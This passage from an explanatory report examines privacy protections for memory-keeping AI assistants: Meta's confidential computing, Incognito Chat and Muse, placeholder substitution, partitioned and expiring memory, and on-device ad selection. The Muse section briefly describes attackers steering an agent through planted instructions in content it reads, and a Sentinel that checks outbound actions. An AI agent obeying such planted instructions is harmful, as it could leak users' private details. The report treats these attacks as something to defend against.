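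By the launch, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from how Meta had built the system, not from the idea of protected hardware, but it expected other companies to make the same mistakes. A company that offers confidential computing without publishing an outside audit therefore deserves some doubt.

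The hardware has limits too. According to Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), AMD's processor protections do not cover certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as a program's use of the processor's cache. The memory of the NVIDIA graphics chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips when a model needs several. To protect those links, Meta relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. A skilled insider at a data center might be able to exploit these weaknesses, but they would be of little use to a thief with a stolen password.

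### Incognito Chat and the encryption promised for Muse

Meta launched Incognito Chat, which runs on Private Processing, in May 2026. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody else, including Meta, can read the conversations and that Meta does not save them. OpenAI and Google delete temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini after a short time, but can read them until then. A court can also order a provider to keep chats it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI. Such an order would preserve little if the system never stored the chats.

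The protected server keeps nothing between messages, so the user's phone resends the conversation with each new message. When the user closes the app or locks the phone, the session ends and the context is gone. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) points out that people can still copy or screenshot the answers, and that Meta's announcement contains no separate policy on training.

Web searches are a bigger gap. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query, which leaves the protected hardware as readable text and goes through Meta to a search engine. Meta removes the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and lets users turn searching off. But a short query can still include sensitive details, such as "multiple sclerosis treatment time off work rights Ohio", which is 54 characters long.

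There are also doubts about the public log. TechRepublic reports that Secorizon, a security firm, examined 40 sections of it in May. The entry number in each section should rise by one with each new signature, but thirty sections were still at their first number and the other ten had never started. Meta's October paper describes publishing one list every three hours, which would make 56 entries a week. Either Meta was not yet using the log as it now describes, or Secorizon's view of it was incomplete. The finding doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats, but it weakens the claim that outsiders could verify at the time that it couldn't.

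Keeping chats secret from Meta also has a drawback. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinize an AI system when its own maker can't see what people ask. Safety software running inside the protected hardware can do some of this scrutiny. Meta's design allows for models that classify messages there, and it hides the amount of traffic to them so that staff can't guess the results. Such software could block a dangerous answer, but it could not leave the kind of record that families have used in lawsuits over shootings.

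Muse is harder to protect because it must keep a record of its user to be useful. Other users' agents cannot access the machine an agent runs on, but Meta can. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton of Meta told Wired that the company could technically look inside, though its policies forbid it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that, by default, Meta can also use the queries that Muse sends to its models, though users can opt out.

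Meta has promised to release Muse Confidential VM, a version of Muse in which only the user holds the encryption key, by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so yet. Until it does, the privacy of a Muse user's files depends on Meta following its own policy.

Encrypting the agent's machine would not by itself prevent Meta from reading people's conversations. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the machine sends some data elsewhere for a model to process and some for monitoring how the system performs. Meta would therefore have to protect the servers that run the model as well. An agent that works overnight also needs to read its files while its user is asleep, so the protected machine would presumably have to hold the key during that time. Any email that Muse sends, or anything it lists on Facebook Marketplace, leaves the protected machine in readable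 form.

### Replacing private details with placeholders

Another approach uses an ordinary cloud service but keeps selected details from it. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model on the user's device that finds private details in each message and replaces them with labels. The first email address becomes EMAIL_1, and the second becomes EMAIL_2. The cloud service stores and searches the labeled text. The device keeps a list of what each label stands for and puts the real details back into the reply before the user sees it.

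MemPrivacy sorts details into four levels. The lowest covers ordinary tastes and habits, which always go to the cloud. The second covers details that identify a person, and the third covers those whose exposure could cause serious harm, such as medical and financial records. The fourth and highest covers details that someone could exploit directly. Users choose the level at which the software starts replacing details.

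To measure the cost, Chen and colleagues compared the reply a user gets with the one the cloud service would have given if it had seen everything:

$$L = U(Y_{\text{ideal}}) - U(\hat{Y}).$$

When the device replaced private details before sending text to the cloud service and restored them in the reply, the reply was nearly as useful as one based on the full text. The loss in usefulness stayed within 1.6% across several widely used memory systems. Blanking the details out entirely did worse, because the cloud service could no longer tell an address from an illness.

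A low average can hide the cases that matter most to a particular user. Labels work well for details that the cloud service only has to pass along, such as the address on an invitation, but badly for details it must reason about. If Denise's phone replaces "milk allergy" with a label for a health condition, the service won't have the information it needs to leave out the cheese. She would have to let the phone send her allergies, and a setting that allowed this by level would also let it send other medical facts.

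The service still knows whose account it is, and the label itself may reveal that the user has a medical condition. The rest of the text can reveal more. In the Reddit study described earlier, GPT-4 could often identify people's locations even after a commercial tool had removed place names. MemPrivacy is more selective than that tool, so it would leave at least as much information for a model to use.

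### Separate and expiring memories

Hiding data from the provider does not stop the assistant from putting Denise's diagnosis in an email to her manager, but dividing the assistant's memory could. The software would keep a separate store for each part of a user's life, such as work, health or family, and add only the relevant one to each message to the model, instead of everything it has stored. If Denise wrote to her manager from the work setting, the model would never receive the diagnosis and so could not reveal it by mistake.

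Denise has to remember to switch between settings herself or rely on software that will sometimes choose the wrong one. Separating the stores also blocks useful facts. If Denise planned an office picnic open to families, the work store would not contain Owen's allergy. PersistBench, the test of irrelevant memories described earlier, found a similar trade-off when a second model chose which memories to pass on.

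Automatic expiry limits how much data can be misused. Someone who sends 30 messages a day for two years creates 21,900 messages. If the provider erases each one after 90 days, a thief or a court would find about 2,700, or 12%. But a fixed period suits some facts better than others. A note that someone may move before March is useless by April, while an allergy may last for years.

Expiry also has to cover the conclusions drawn from a message. An assistant that rewrites its summary of a user every night could copy a fact forward long after the original chat had expired. To prevent this, the software would have to record where each line of the summary came from and remove the line when its last source expires. Deleting by source would also help with the problem reported in the FORGETMENOT audit, where facts came back after users deleted them.

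Agents need a further protection because they can act. In Muse, a separate program called the Sentinel checks whatever the agent tries to send to the internet, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. The agent can use stored passwords but can't see them. Sheasha says Meta designed the system assuming that an attacker may already be influencing the agent through something it has read. Meta pays up to $130,000 to anyone who shows that such an attack works on a single user. A check like this can stop an email to a stranger, but an email to Denise's manager looks legitimate, and only Denise can tell that one sentence in it shouldn't be there.

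### An ad that the provider never sees

Profile-based advertising doesn't require the provider to read the profile. In the auction for Ray's attention, the provider's servers predicted how likely he was to click on each ad. His phone could do the same:

1. The provider sends the phone several hundred ads, each with its bid $b$.
2. The phone uses Ray's profile, which never leaves it, to predict the chance $p$ that he will click on each one.
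3. It shows the ad with the highest value of $b \times p$.
4. It reports to the provider only that someone saw or clicked on the ad, so that the provider can bill the advertiser.

With the numbers used earlier, the lender still wins the auction. Ray gets the loan ad four days before payday, and the provider never learns that he has separated from his wife or is short of money. Google built roughly this kind of auction into its Chrome browser, using records of people's visits to websites, and announced in October 2025 that it would retire the feature.

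The same software could run in confidential hardware. The provider could then earn money from ads chosen using a user's conversations while truthfully saying that nobody at the company can read them. Meta's promise that Muse does not share conversations or machine data with its ad systems would not clearly exclude this, because the software could choose ads inside that hardware without sending the data to the ad systems. There is no evidence that Meta plans to do this.

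This arrangement would still protect Ray from contractors, a leak of the provider's records and a court order to the provider. It would not protect him from an ad that exploits his lack of money, or from what the lender can learn from a click.

Confidential computing can limit how a company uses data if outsiders can inspect all of the software that handles it. If the published program had no code for choosing ads, and users' devices would connect only to that program, the limit would not depend on trust in the company. Meta's system does not meet this standard, because researchers can inspect its programs but not the models or their standing instructions, which Meta keeps private. The log can show that Meta has changed the instructions but not their content, which could include a few lines of ordinary text telling a model to favor a sponsor's products.

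### Which protection works against which threat

The table assumes that each protection works as designed. "Court" means only a court order to the provider, though a court can also order users to hand over what they hold.

| Protection | Provider and its staff | Outside attacker | Court | Ads chosen from the profile | Assistant's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on the device | Strong | Moves the risk to the device | Strong | None; the device can choose ads | None |
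| Confidential computing | Strong, apart from flaws and data that leaves | Strong against stolen server data; weak against a stolen phone | Strong if nothing is stored or only the user has the key | None, unless outsiders can inspect everything | None |
| Ordinary temporary chat | Weak until deletion | Limits how much there is to steal | Weak if an order stops deletion | Depends on the provider's rules | Keeps facts out of later chats |
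| Separate memories | None | Weak | None | Only if the ad system obeys the same walls | Good between settings, none within one |
| Automatic expiry | Strong after the date | Limits how much there is to steal | Strong for what is already gone | Limits how far back ads can draw | Removes outdated facts |
| Placeholders | Good for the details replaced | Good for stolen server data | Good for the details replaced | Weak; topics and habits remain | Weak; the device restores the details |
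| Approval before sending | None | Good against planted instructions, but not complete | None | None | Good if the user reads the draft |

The two protections that are most effective against the provider don't prevent the assistant's mistakes. Someone who mainly worries that the assistant will write an awkward email to their manager would gain more from keeping separate memories and regularly reading drafts than from the best encryption available.

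### Whether a useful assistant has to know everything

Defenders of broad access can argue that protections like these would ruin the product, because nobody can predict which fact an assistant will need. PersistBench supports them on one point, since strictly filtering memories by similarity removed almost all of their benefit.

Other results suggest otherwise. Placeholders reduced performance by at most 1.6% in the MemPrivacy tests. In PersistBench, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than most models at both using helpful memories and ignoring irrelevant ones. Storing less can even improve an assistant's memory. In *Personalize-then-Store*, Kim and colleagues (2026) invented histories of 15 to 20 months for 20 people, each with some long projects and some passing questions. One person might plan a honeymoon over many conversations, while another asks about travel only once.

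Memory systems with limited space kept substantially more of the important facts when they skipped passing conversations that had been identified in advance. When software had to identify those conversations, the gains were small. The researchers were testing memory, not privacy, and a provider with unlimited space would gain less from skipping them. But the result contradicts the idea that an assistant gets better with everything it stores.

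The argument for broad access also fails to distinguish the assistant from its provider. To claim a refund on a television, an agent has to read its user's purchase records, but nobody at the provider has to read them, and the provider doesn't need a copy that it can read. Incognito Chat already works from a history that the user's phone sends with each message. A phone could send years of memories in the same way, though this would make inputs longer and require keeping several devices in sync. The provider would lose training data, some of its ability to investigate abuse, and the option of selling ads based on profiles it can read. Of these, only the loss of training data would make the assistant less useful, and only over time.
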